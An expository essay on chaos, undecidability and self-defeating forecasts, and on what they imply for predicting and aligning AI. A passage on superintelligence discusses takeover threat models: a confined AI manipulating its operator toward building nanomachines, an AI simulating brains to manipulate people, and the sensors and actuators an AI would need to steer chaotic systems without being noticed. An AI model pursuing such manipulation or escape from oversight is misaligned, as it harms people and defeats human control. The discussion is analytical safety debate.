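# Unpredictability in Self-Referential and Feedback Systems, and Whether It Applies to Neural Networks

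## What it means for a system to be unpredictable

Some systems feed their output back in as input, and some statements and programs refer to themselves. Mathematicians and physicists have proved that certain systems of both kinds are unpredictable in some sense. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often reduce these results to the claim that self-referential and feedback systems are unpredictable in principle, and that neural networks, the programs behind current AI, are such systems.

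Several authors base conclusions about AI safety on results of this kind. Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), cites theorems about programs and about moving particles, and concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines chaos with Gödel's incompleteness theorem and argues that no computable agent can, in general, work out how far ahead it can predict. Others apply the theorems to alignment, the task of making an AI's aims match people's. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) calls full alignment impossible, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no procedure can verify it for a system that can run any program. However, CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out in its *Response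 to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorems concern arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem for arbitrary AI models but argue that people can build models with a proof of alignment. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that the usual theorem settles the matter for machines' traits.

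These papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because "unpredictable" has several meanings. A proof that a system is unpredictable in one sense seldom shows that it is unpredictable in another.

### States, rules and loops

A mathematical description of a changing system needs a state, which is everything about the system that matters for what comes next, and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. Applying the rule repeatedly to its own result gives an iterated map, written x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where x(t) is the state at step t and f is the rule. For example, if you type any number into a pocket calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles near 0.739 within a few dozen presses and stays there. That value is a fixed point, which means the rule maps it to itself. You can therefore predict the hundredth result without knowing the starting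 number.

The calculator is used here as a feedback system, a system whose output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control engineering textbook, defines feedback as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating, which changes the temperature the thermostat reads next. This loop makes the room's temperature easier to predict. A forecast of about 20 degrees will nearly always be right, whereas without the loop the evening temperature would depend on the weather, the windows and the number of guests.

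When a microphone stands beside its own loudspeaker, sound from the loudspeaker enters the microphone and comes out of the loudspeaker again. If each round trip makes the sound 10 percent stronger, fifty trips make it more than a hundred times stronger, and a faint hiss becomes a howl. If each trip weakens the sound by 10 percent, the hiss dies away. The wiring is the same in both cases, so the presence of a loop does not determine whether a system is stable, let alone whether anyone can predict it. A sound engineer can predict even the howl, and can tell beforehand that the resonances of the room and the equipment will set its pitch.

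Self-reference is a different property, which a statement, program or forecast has when it is about itself or when someone applies it to its own description. The standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) works through. If the sentence is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true. Either way there is a contradiction. The contradiction comes from self-reference together with the word "not", and self-reference alone does not produce one. For example, "This sentence is true" leads to no contradiction, and "This sentence contains four words" is false because it contains five.

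Self-reference and feedback can occur separately. The liar sentence refers to itself, but it has no steps and no output that becomes its next input. A thermostat has feedback but contains no description of itself. A theorem that depends on one of these properties therefore does not automatically carry over to systems that have only the other.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

In the most familiar sense, a system is unpredictable because small errors grow. One example is a procedure that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops whatever stands before the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.314159, the results are 0.14159, 0.4159 and so on, with the digits moving one place to the left at each step. Someone who has measured the starting value to six digits has no known digits left after six steps and can only guess from then on. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability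 in Dynamical Systems*, describes a textbook example of chaos in the same way, with a prediction t steps ahead requiring roughly t digits of the starting state. Using those digits is trivial, since the leading digit after a million steps is the one a million places after the first digit of the original number. The forecaster lacks only a precise enough measurement, which no amount of intelligence can supply. The research group AI Impacts notes that chaos therefore also limits what an AI could plan, wherever the plan needs long chains of exact predictions about the world.

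A second kind of unpredictability arises when no algorithm answers the question in every case. The usual formal definition of an algorithm is based on the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. At each step, it reads the symbol in one square and, depending on that symbol and its internal state, may write a new symbol, change its state and move one square left or right. Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary programming language can express. Computer scientists call a system Turing-complete if it can simulate any Turing machine, given suitable input and unlimited time and memory.

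A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Turing proved that the class of questions of the form "will this machine, started on this input, ever stop?" is undecidable. A single question can't be undecidable in this sense, because its answer is either yes or no, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly.

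Moore showed that a single particle bouncing between suitably shaped mirrors can imitate any Turing machine, so whether the particle ever reaches a certain region is also undecidable. In *Undecidable dynamics* (1990), a commentary on Moore's result, the physicist Charles Bennett wrote that a chaotic system "exponentially amplifies ignorance of its initial condition". An undecidable system's long-term behaviour, by contrast, is fully determined and yet "unpredictable even from total knowledge of the initial condition" (quoted in Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics*, 2017). Knowing the complete starting number removes the difficulty in the digit example, but the difficulty remains for Moore's particle even when its exact position is known.

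Prokopenko and colleagues trace undecidability to three conditions: programs must be able to serve as data for other programs, and the system must have unlimited memory and be able to carry out negation. Bennett's example uses all three. A universal computer that could predict whether it would halt could also be programmed to halt only if it predicted that it would not, which is a contradiction like that of the liar sentence. Without unlimited memory, a deterministic machine has only finitely many states, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains that one could in principle understand such a system by listing all its configurations. In practice the list would be too long, since 300 bits of memory already allow more configurations than there are atoms in the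 observable universe.

Announcing a forecast can also make it fail. Suppose a lamp has a simple circuit that detects any announced prediction of whether the lamp will be on or off, then does the opposite. The lamp is neither chaotic nor complicated, and an observer in the next room who writes the forecast down without announcing it can be right every time. This obstacle arises only when the forecast reaches the system. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) studies a predictor that is part of the quantum-control system whose recorded bit it must predict. There too, the limit comes from self-reference, not quantum randomness.

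In the last sense, a system is unpredictable when there is no quicker way to learn its outcome than to run it. A formula gives the value of a savings account after a thousand years without calculating each year in between. Other processes have no such shortcut, and the best anyone can do, in Moore's words, is "to simulate the system and see what happens". The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this computational irreducibility. It is a weaker obstacle than undecidability, because running the system may well give the answer after a known and modest number of steps. Someone who runs a copy on a faster computer can still learn the outcome before the original produces it, and someone who runs a copy in a sealed test environment can observe the outcome where it does no harm.

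### Trajectories, frequencies and guarantees

Whether a system is predictable also depends on what one wants to know about it. A casino cannot predict the next number on a roulette wheel, let alone the wheel's trajectory, which is its exact sequence of states. It can predict very well how often each number will come up over a year, which is the wheel's statistical behaviour. It can also guarantee, without knowing the trajectory or counting results, that the number 40 will never come up, because the wheel has no such pocket.

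When physicists took up chaos, Moore recalls, they gave up on finding a formula for all future time and measured averages and scaling laws instead. This worked because the individual trajectories were essentially random. It fails for Moore's own systems, where anyone can calculate an average over a finite number of steps, but no algorithm computes the long-run average in every case. Ordinary chaos is therefore not enough to show that a system is statistically unpredictable, which requires a construction like Moore's. Irreducible systems can also be tractable if one asks for less detail. Yampolskiy reports Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some processes with no shortcut at the level of fine detail do have one for their large-scale behaviour.

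Yampolskiy's own argument about AI concerns trajectories. He argues that a person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, citing the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers did not know which moves it would make but did expect it to try to win. But being unable to predict a system's moves does not rule out guarantees about them, so it does not follow that AI can never be 100% safe. A chess program that chooses only from a correctly generated list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, even if it plays far better than its programmers. Whether anyone can define "safe" so that a comparable construction exists for a general AI is a separate and hard question.

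Statistics do not give guarantees either. If a tester runs a system 10,000 times and a certain failure never occurs, its probability could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95 percent bound). Over a billion uses, that would allow about 300,000 failures, and the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. People who argue about predicting AI often have different standards in mind. The forum essay *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* argues that aligning an AI requires predicting some of its behaviour, and that this may be impossible for computationally universal systems. One reader rejected the standard without disputing the theorem, replying that most people working on alignment had given up on guarantees long ago.

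### Where a language model repeats itself

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight that represents the strength of the connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed simple function to the sum and passes on the result. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with more examples. For the largest models, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and involves billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

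A language model is a neural network that receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called the context, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) identifies three places where such a model is iterated.

The passage through a neural network's layers resembles an iterated map. Each layer adds a correction to the current list of numbers: h(k+1) = h(k) + fₖ(h(k)), where h(k) is the list after k layers. But every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at each step, and the process stops after between 6 and about 100 steps. Concepts that describe long-run behavior, such as an attractor (a state or set of states that trajectories move towards), therefore apply only in finite-time versions.

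Training is also an iteration. Its state is the full set of weights, often billions of numbers, and each step changes them slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest form, w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t), where w(t) is the set of weights, g(t) is the slope of the error on the current examples, and η is the step size. The examples usually come in random order and the step size changes during training, so this rule does not stay fixed either.

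The third is autoregressive generation, the writing of text one token at a time. The software picks a token according to the model's probabilities and appends it to the context, then runs the model again on the longer text. This is plainly feedback, and each cycle includes a full pass through the model's layers. The weights don't change during generation. The state is the entire context, which grows with every token, so the system never returns exactly to an earlier state. Even when a model seems stuck in a loop, only its recent words are repeating.

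Ganguly suggests that errors which build up over long chains of reasoning may be an instance of the limited prediction horizon of chaotic systems, but calls this reading "illustrative rather than empirical". Text generation usually also involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at any temperature above zero, two runs from the same prompt can differ from the first token without any small error having grown. Recording the random numbers and reusing them removes this uncertainty. A model that reads its own last paragraph refers to itself in the logician's sense only if the text describes the model or predicts what it will do next.

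## The logistic map and pinball: how feedback amplifies a small error

Whether a microphone beside its own loudspeaker produces a howl or silence depends on one number, the factor by which each round trip changes the strength of the sound. Some feedback systems can also do a third thing. Their state stays within fixed bounds and never repeats, although chance plays no part, and small differences grow exponentially on average. This is chaos, and its standard example is the logistic map:

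x(t+1) = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

*Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (May, 1976) uses this rule to model insects whose generations do not overlap. The variable x is the size of this year's population on a scale from 0 to 1, and r measures how fast the insects multiply when they have plenty of room. When x is small, next year's population is about r times this year's. As x approaches 1, the factor 1 − x approaches zero, and overcrowding leaves almost no survivors.

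### The same rule at two settings

With r = 2.8 and a starting population of 0.2, the next values are 0.448, 0.692, 0.596, 0.674, 0.615 and 0.663. They approach a fixed point near 0.643, alternating below and above it. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) and solving gives this point as x = 1 − 1/r.

How an error changes from one year to the next depends on the slope of the rule, f′(x) = r(1 − 2x). At the fixed point the slope is 2 − r, which here is −0.8. A population 0.01 above the fixed point is therefore about 0.008 below it a year later, and 0.0064 above it the year after. After twenty years, about 1 percent of the original error remains. Because the error shrinks, a forecaster with a poor count of the insects, or none, can predict the population more accurately for the fiftieth year than for the second.

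May showed that the fixed point attracts every population between 0 and 1 as long as r lies between 1 and 3. Above 3, the slope at the fixed point is steeper than −1, so errors near it grow, and the population alternates between two values (about 0.479 and 0.824 at r = 3.3). As r rises further, the cycle lengthens to four years, then eight, then sixteen, doubling at ever closer values of r until r reaches about 3.57. These cycles are predictable too, since anyone who knows the cycle and the population's place in it can forecast any number of years ahead.

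Beyond 3.57 chaos becomes possible, and at r = 4 it is fully developed. Here are two runs at r = 4 that start one thousandth apart:

| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.6400 | 0.6424 | 0.0024 |
| 2 | 0.9216 | 0.9189 | 0.0027 |
| 3 | 0.2890 | 0.2981 | 0.0091 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8370 | 0.0150 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5458 | 0.0396 |
| 6 | 0.9708 | 0.9916 | 0.0208 |
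| 7 | 0.1133 | 0.0333 | 0.0800 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.1288 | 0.2732 |
| 9 | 0.9616 | 0.4488 | 0.5128 |

After nine steps, one population is near its maximum and the other is at less than half of that. The rule and the feedback are the same as before except for the value of r.

An approximate value of r may not be enough to tell which kind of behaviour to expect. Between about 3.828 and 3.850, in the middle of the chaotic range, nearly every population settles into a cycle of three years or one of its doublings. Knill (2005) notes in *Lyapunov Exponent* that every interval of r, however short, contains values that produce a stable cycle. This matters less in practice, because May found that most of the ranges with stable cycles are extremely narrow and that a population typically needs many thousands of generations to settle into its cycle. Until then, its movements would look random to an observer.

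### How long a forecast lasts

The gap in the table does not double at every step, because the slope depends on the population x. At r = 4 the slope is 4(1 − 2x), whose size ranges from 0 at x = 0.5 to 4 at x = 0 and x = 1. The gap shrinks between steps 5 and 6 because both populations are near 0.5.

To find the growth of a small error over many steps, one multiplies the slopes at all the states along the way. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and dividing by the number of steps gives an average. The Lyapunov exponent is the value this average approaches in the long run:

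λ = average of ln|f′(x)| along the trajectory

At r = 2.8 the trajectory converges to the fixed point, so λ = ln 0.8, or about −0.22, and errors shrink. At r = 4, λ = ln 2, or about 0.69, and errors double each step on average.

The figure of exactly 2 comes from a change of scale. The population x can be written as sin²(πy/2), where y is between 0 and 1. By the double-angle formula, each step then replaces y with 2y if y is at most ½, and with 2 − 2y otherwise. This rule has a slope of 2 or −2 everywhere, so each step exactly doubles a small error in y. Knill shows that the rules for x and y have the same exponent, which is ln 2 for almost every starting population. One exception is a population of exactly 0, which never changes. The rule for x has a slope of 4 there, so the exponent is ln 4.

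The rule for y also shows why the errors produce chaos. Each step stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it back onto itself. Stretching alone would not produce chaos. If a bank balance doubles every year, any error in it doubles too, but the error stays the same percentage of the balance, so the forecast gets no worse.

From the exponent one can calculate the prediction horizon, the number of steps until an initial error grows as large as the tolerated error. An initial error ε grows to about ε·e^(λT) after T steps. Setting this equal to the tolerated error Δ and solving for T gives

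T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε)

At r = 4, a small error doubles at each step on average, so an error of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 0.1 after about 30 steps. Thiffeault, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, gives students a short program that runs the map from two starting points 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and the gap between the runs grows at close to this rate.

Because the formula contains a logarithm, even a much more precise initial measurement extends the forecast only slightly. Each further decimal digit adds only about 3.3 steps, so a forecast 1,000 steps ahead would need about 300 correct digits, far more than any physical measurement provides. Rounding errors limit calculation in the same way. Knill calculates that an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to the full size of the scale in about 53 steps. Ordinary computer arithmetic makes rounding errors of about that size, so after some fifty steps the computed values no longer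 follow the true trajectory from the chosen starting point.

The horizon is a rule of thumb, though, because the exponent is a long-run average. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* shows that this average often misstates how fast errors grow during the short period when a forecast is useful. Errors also stop growing once they are about as large as the attractor, since two populations on a scale from 0 to 1 can't be more than 1 apart.

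Extra precision may help even less in forecasting the weather. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024, Physics Today) recounts an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores whatever is smaller than a box. If a model can forecast seven days ahead, halving the width of its boxes adds only 3.5 days, because errors at the newly included smaller scale grow twice as fast. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the gains keep shrinking by half, so the total never exceeds 14 days, however small the boxes become. If Lorenz was right, no improvement in measurement can extend weather forecasts beyond a fixed limit, whereas a forecaster with enough digits could predict the logistic map as far ahead as they liked.

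### What remains predictable at r = 4

May concluded that in the chaotic range "long term prediction is nevertheless impossible", even for someone who knows the rule exactly. This applies to trajectories that start from a measured value, but not to every question about the map.

Weisstein's *Logistic Map--r=4* gives a formula for the map's state after any number of steps when r = 4. It can be written as x(t) = sin²(2ᵗ·θ), where θ is the angle whose sine is the square root of x(0). With it, one can calculate the millionth value without calculating the first 999,999. But the formula doubles any error in θ at every step, just as the map does, so the millionth value requires about 300,000 correct digits of θ. The map at r = 4 is therefore chaotic but not computationally irreducible.

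The map's statistical behaviour at r = 4 is also known exactly. On the y scale, each short range of values receives its members from two ranges half as long, so populations that start out evenly spread remain evenly spread. Converting back to x gives the share of time that a typical trajectory spends near each value:

density at x = 1 / (π·√(x(1 − x)))

The density is lowest in the middle and rises steeply towards both ends. A typical population spends about 20 percent of its years below 0.1, another 20 percent above 0.9, and only 6 percent between 0.45 and 0.55. Thiffeault's program also starts 20,000 populations at random and runs them for 50 steps, after which their distribution closely matches this curve. A forecaster who cannot predict the population in year 100 can still calculate that it has a one in five chance of being near collapse, below 0.1, and how often such years will occur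 over a century.

In some chaotic systems, however, the frequencies themselves drift unpredictably, as Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Others have several kinds of long-run behaviour, and the starting state determines which one occurs. For systems like these, we cannot tell whether the statistics are predictable just from knowing that the trajectory is unpredictable.

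### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Physicists often explain chaos with a simplified game of pinball in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. ChaosBook, a graduate textbook by Predrag Cvitanović and co-authors, explains why the game needs three disks. With one or two, nearby paths separate and never meet again, which is stretching without folding. With three, the ball can go to either of the other two disks after each bounce, so there are 4,096 possible routes of twelve bounces from a given disk. Paths that have separated can then come close together again.

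Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast an error grows in this game. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. If two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart, they strike its curved surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. The reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2d/R. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L/R = 5 times as far apart as before.

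Twelve bounces multiply the original distance by 5¹², about 240 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however advanced its instruments, can predict the ball's path between the disks for more than twelve bounces.

The figure of twelve bounces assumes that the ball can be aimed no more finely than the width of an atom. Heninger bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. But the principle allows far finer precision for something as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap could have a position definite to about 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times finer than the width of an atom. Vibrations in the disks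 would probably spoil the aim long before that. Even without vibrations, the horizon would move only from 12 bounces to about 22, so Heninger's point about diminishing returns still holds.

### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson use calculations of this kind to argue more generally that some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance, even for a superintelligence. They define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability or unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. People often assume that such a system would far surpass humans at almost everything. AI Impacts illustrates the argument with three games. Children can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess left plenty of room to improve on the best humans, and computers have outplayed them since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces,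 and more intelligence does not help.

The argument affects what people should fear from AI. AI Impacts describes a familiar kind of story in which an AI confined to a computer says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. No intelligence could calculate such a chain, because its outcome would depend at some point on a chaotic system. An AI that tried to manipulate people by simulating their brains would have the same problem. AI Impacts estimates that where neurons behave chaotically, small differences typically become important in less than a second, so even a nearly perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original.

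This argument is convincing against plans that someone fixes in advance and leaves to run. It is much weaker as evidence of a limit on what an AI could achieve, as critics of the essays objected.

Heninger's essay already contains part of the objection. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep the ball away from the disks as much as they can, so the twelve-bounce limit, which applies there, sets no ceiling on their scores. Showing that pinball has a low ceiling would require a limit on this strategy, and Heninger gives none. The claim that nobody can perform consistently well without predicting what will happen is false for pinball, Heninger's example, unless it refers only to the parts of the game that a player has to predict.

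Repeated correction can also control a system that nobody can forecast. The logistic map at r = 4 has a fixed point at 0.75 with a slope of −2, so small errors near it double at every step. If an operator measures the state to within 0.001 at each step and then shifts it toward 0.75 by the measured distance, an error of at most 0.001 remains. The map doubles this to about 0.002, and the next shift reduces it to at most 0.001 again. The operator can therefore hold the state within about 0.002 of 0.75 indefinitely, with shifts of no more than about 0.003. A forecast from a single measurement of the same accuracy would be off by 0.1 after about seven steps. The operator can first wait for the state to come near 0.75, since the density formula implies that an uncontrolled trajectory comes within 0.002 of that value about once in 340 steps.

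Here the sensitivity that ruins forecasts helps the operator, because small pushes have large effects. But the operator has to keep measuring and pushing, or the state is likely to be 0.1 away from 0.75 within about six steps. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can influence somewhat by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. An AI that wanted to steer a chaotic system would therefore need continued access to sensors and some means of acting. People might notice or withhold these, so chaos affects which dangerous plans are practical, though it doesn't rule them all out.

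A player can win without being able to predict everything that will happen. Nobody can predict the dice in backgammon, yet the better player wins most long matches. An AI competing with people would face the same chaos and would only need to handle it better than they do. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could beat humans at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. Chaos also doesn't make planning useless, since people have built cities and gone to the moon in the same chaotic world.

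AI Impacts also discusses a more moderate version, proposed by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They argue that intelligence matters more for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than for long-term ones, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, people assisted by narrow AI systems might be able to compete with a superintelligence in running companies or countries. AI Impacts doubts this, because good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to find, and because the Swedish figures could mean that leaders trade away some intelligence for other qualities they need, such as charisma. Chaos may reduce the advantage of greater intelligence, but the argument doesn't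 show that it nearly eliminates it.

How much an AI could gain from extra intelligence therefore depends on the task, especially on whether success requires a long, exact forecast with no chance to correct it. Heninger and Johnson accept that intelligence remains useful in a chaotic world, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed.

This debate is about what an AI can predict, and the pinball calculation does not show whether people can predict the AI. The operator in the example above could be a program a few lines long. Anyone who read it would know how it would respond to every possible measurement, even though the system it controls would be chaotic without it. A program's exact actions next month may well be unpredictable because they depend on next month's weather, but its response to any given weather can still be guaranteed. An AI could also be chaotic internally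 while doing a job as simple as running a thermostat. To show that it is chaotic, one would have to examine the AI's own loops and check whether small differences grow in them on average while the state stays within bounds, as researchers have done for language models that receive their own output.

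## Forecasts that change what they forecast

People and computers can read a forecast and act on it, whereas a pinball and the insects in the logistic map behave the same way whether or not anyone predicts them. Once a forecast reaches the system it is about, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome, so a forecaster can be wrong even with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power.

### A device that does the opposite

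The simplest example is the lamp that does the opposite of any announced prediction. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write such a case as a short derivation. A forecaster must print a forecast P, either 0 or 1, and some time later a device performs an action A, also 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if

P = A

The device reads the printed forecast and does the opposite, so

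A = not-P

Together these give

P = not-P

which has no solution. If the forecaster prints 0, the device does 1, and if the forecaster prints 1, the device does 0. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

The device needs no free will, chance or complicated machinery. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a tabletop box with a red and a green light, and points out that any system that computes a function with two possible values could serve as the device. Knowing more about the device does not help the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster has a rule to print 0 whenever the equations have no solution. Everyone who knows the rule, including the forecaster, then knows that the device will do 1. But the forecaster still cannot print a correct forecast, because if it printed 1, the device would do 0.

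The action is therefore perfectly predictable, as long as the prediction never reaches the device. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictor. An external predictor is an imagined observer outside the universe who knows its starting state and its laws. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, so its forecast is a physical event with effects of its own. In a deterministic universe, the starting state and the laws already fix both the embedded predictor's forecast, P, and the action, A. Requiring P = A adds a third equation for the same two unknowns, which may not hold. The external predictor's forecast is a separate unknown, P*, which can always equal A because nothing in the universe reacts to it.

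In practice a forecaster can be part of the universe, as long as the forecast has no noticeable effect on the outcome. As Rummens and Cuypers note, astronomers can ignore the gravitational pull of their own calculations on Jupiter. Similarly, someone who predicts what the lamp will do and seals the prediction in an envelope has no noticeable effect on the lamp.

If the action depends on the forecast in some other way, A = f(P), a correct forecast must be a fixed point of the reaction f, meaning that P = f(P). Simple counting suggests that solvable cases are not exceptional, although Rummens and Cuypers regard them as such. With two possible actions, there are four possible reactions: do what the forecast says, do the opposite, always do 0, or always do 1. Only doing the opposite leaves no correct forecast. With many possible actions, a reaction picked at random has about a 63 percent chance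 of having at least one fixed point. Real reactions are not random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often forecasts can succeed, but it shows that a forecast can influence its own outcome and still be correct.

### When the system can work out the forecast itself

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine can fully predict its own future. Part of his argument relies on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. Popper's machine has to predict whether it will later be able to answer such a question about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine would respond to every mathematical question with an error message, and could easily predict that it would do so.

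In the 1960s, Donald MacKay assumed that the brain works like clockwork and asked what happens when a person learns a prediction about their own brain. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* develops the argument with a man called Peter. Peter's computer correctly calculates what he will decide from the state of his brain and the laws of nature, then shows him the result. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes the brain that will make the decision. The prediction may still come true. If the screen shows that Peter will order coffee, as he does every morning, he may read it and order coffee. Takács's conclusion that nobody can predict their own future decisions with certainty is therefore too strong. MacKay's argument shows that a forecast has to allow for its own effect. Whether any forecast can do so depends on whether Peter's reaction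 has a fixed point, which is a forecast that he will still fulfil after reading it.

In 1965, Michael Scriven gave a version of the argument that doesn't require the forecast to be announced. The person making the choice has the same information and calculating ability as the forecaster, and can therefore work out the forecast alone and do the opposite, even if the forecast is kept secret. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966. Rummens and Cuypers place them among the critics who thought the paradox depended on how fast the two sides can calculate, and answer these critics by fixing a deadline. If the forecaster must hand over a forecast an hour before the action, a device built to do the opposite has time to react, however fast the forecaster is.

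That answer works when the forecaster reveals the forecast. If the forecast stays secret, speed matters a great deal, because a chooser with one minute cannot reproduce a calculation that takes the forecaster's computer an hour, unless there is a shortcut.

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to computability. As Takács reports the argument, it has the same form as Turing's proof about halting. If a system can run the algorithm that produces the forecast, it can run that algorithm on itself and do the opposite of what was forecast. An external predictor using the same algorithm would also fail, even from outside the universe. Rummens has replied that this construction is artificial and has little to do with people.

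The box with two lights supports Rummens on one point. It calculates no forecasts, and two lines describe everything it does, so nothing about it is undecidable. Gijsbers's diagnosis fits systems that can run the forecaster's own program. Even in those cases, if the program always finishes, the system falsifies only that program's forecasts. A second forecaster with more time can run the first program to the end, see its forecast, and correctly predict the opposite.

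David Wolpert proved a general theorem of this kind about devices that answer questions about the world they are part of. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* summarises it as saying that for any such finite device, there is a physical situation that contradicts its prediction. For example, suppose the device is asked whether its answer to this very question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". A faster processor or a larger memory makes no difference. But the theorem guarantees only that there is some question the device cannot answer correctly, not that it will be wrong about ordinary questions, or even about most questions concerning itself.

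*Constructive realization* shows how to build such a situation in a laboratory. It starts with any deterministic forecasting program that is certain to finish by a deadline. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result from computability theory, makes it possible to design an experiment whose controller contains a complete description of the experiment itself. The controller gives this description to the program, waits for the predicted bit, and makes the experiment record the opposite bit. In the optical design, a single photon can end up at either of two detectors, and the controller adjusts the apparatus so that the photon goes to the one the program did not predict.

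This proof works only if the controller can run the program on the experiment's description and use the result to affect the outcome of the same run. Engineers can prevent this by letting nothing calculated from the description influence the current run, though they may still log it, audit it or use it to set up later runs. This restriction makes the controller less flexible, but this particular proof then no longer rules out a reliable forecast, though a forecaster still has to find one.

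### What stops a perfect forecaster?

The device also raises a puzzle about the laws of nature. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future because it knew every force in nature and the position of everything. If such an intellect were a computer inside a deterministic universe, its forecast should be correct. But if someone fed that forecast to the box with two lights, it would have to be wrong, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

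Ismael argues that nothing inside the universe can have the information Laplace's intellect needs. In Newton's physics, calculating what happens next requires a list of every object and its motion, and also the knowledge that the list is complete, because an unlisted object could exert a force. Observing more objects never proves that there are no others. The obstacle is clearer in special relativity, where nothing travels faster than light. The present state of a region a billion kilometres away can affect what happens here in an hour, but nobody here can know that state yet.

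In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the forecaster doesn't need to know that the list is complete. If the forecaster has listed everything, guesses that nothing is missing and calculates correctly, the forecast should be right, yet the box will falsify it. Ismael's explanation shows why the forecaster can't know enough, but not why a forecast based on a lucky guess must fail. Dorst adds that the explanation depends on the kind of universe. In a world like the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules, an inhabitant could check that the list was complete by visiting every square up to a clearly marked edge.

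Measurement error does not explain the paradox either. Dorst notes that a designer can make the box insensitive to it, for example by having the green light come on whenever a lever is within a certain range. A forecaster then needs only a rough measurement, so the paradox does not depend on chaos.

Dorst defends a solution that Ismael proposed in a 2016 book and later abandoned. It holds that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, rather than rules that make it happen. The laws therefore depend partly on what the box does after receiving the forecast, so if the box is going to falsify the forecast, the forecaster can't have been using the true laws. Dorst accepts that this works only if the future does not yet exist when the forecaster makes the calculation, an assumption many philosophers and physicists would reject.

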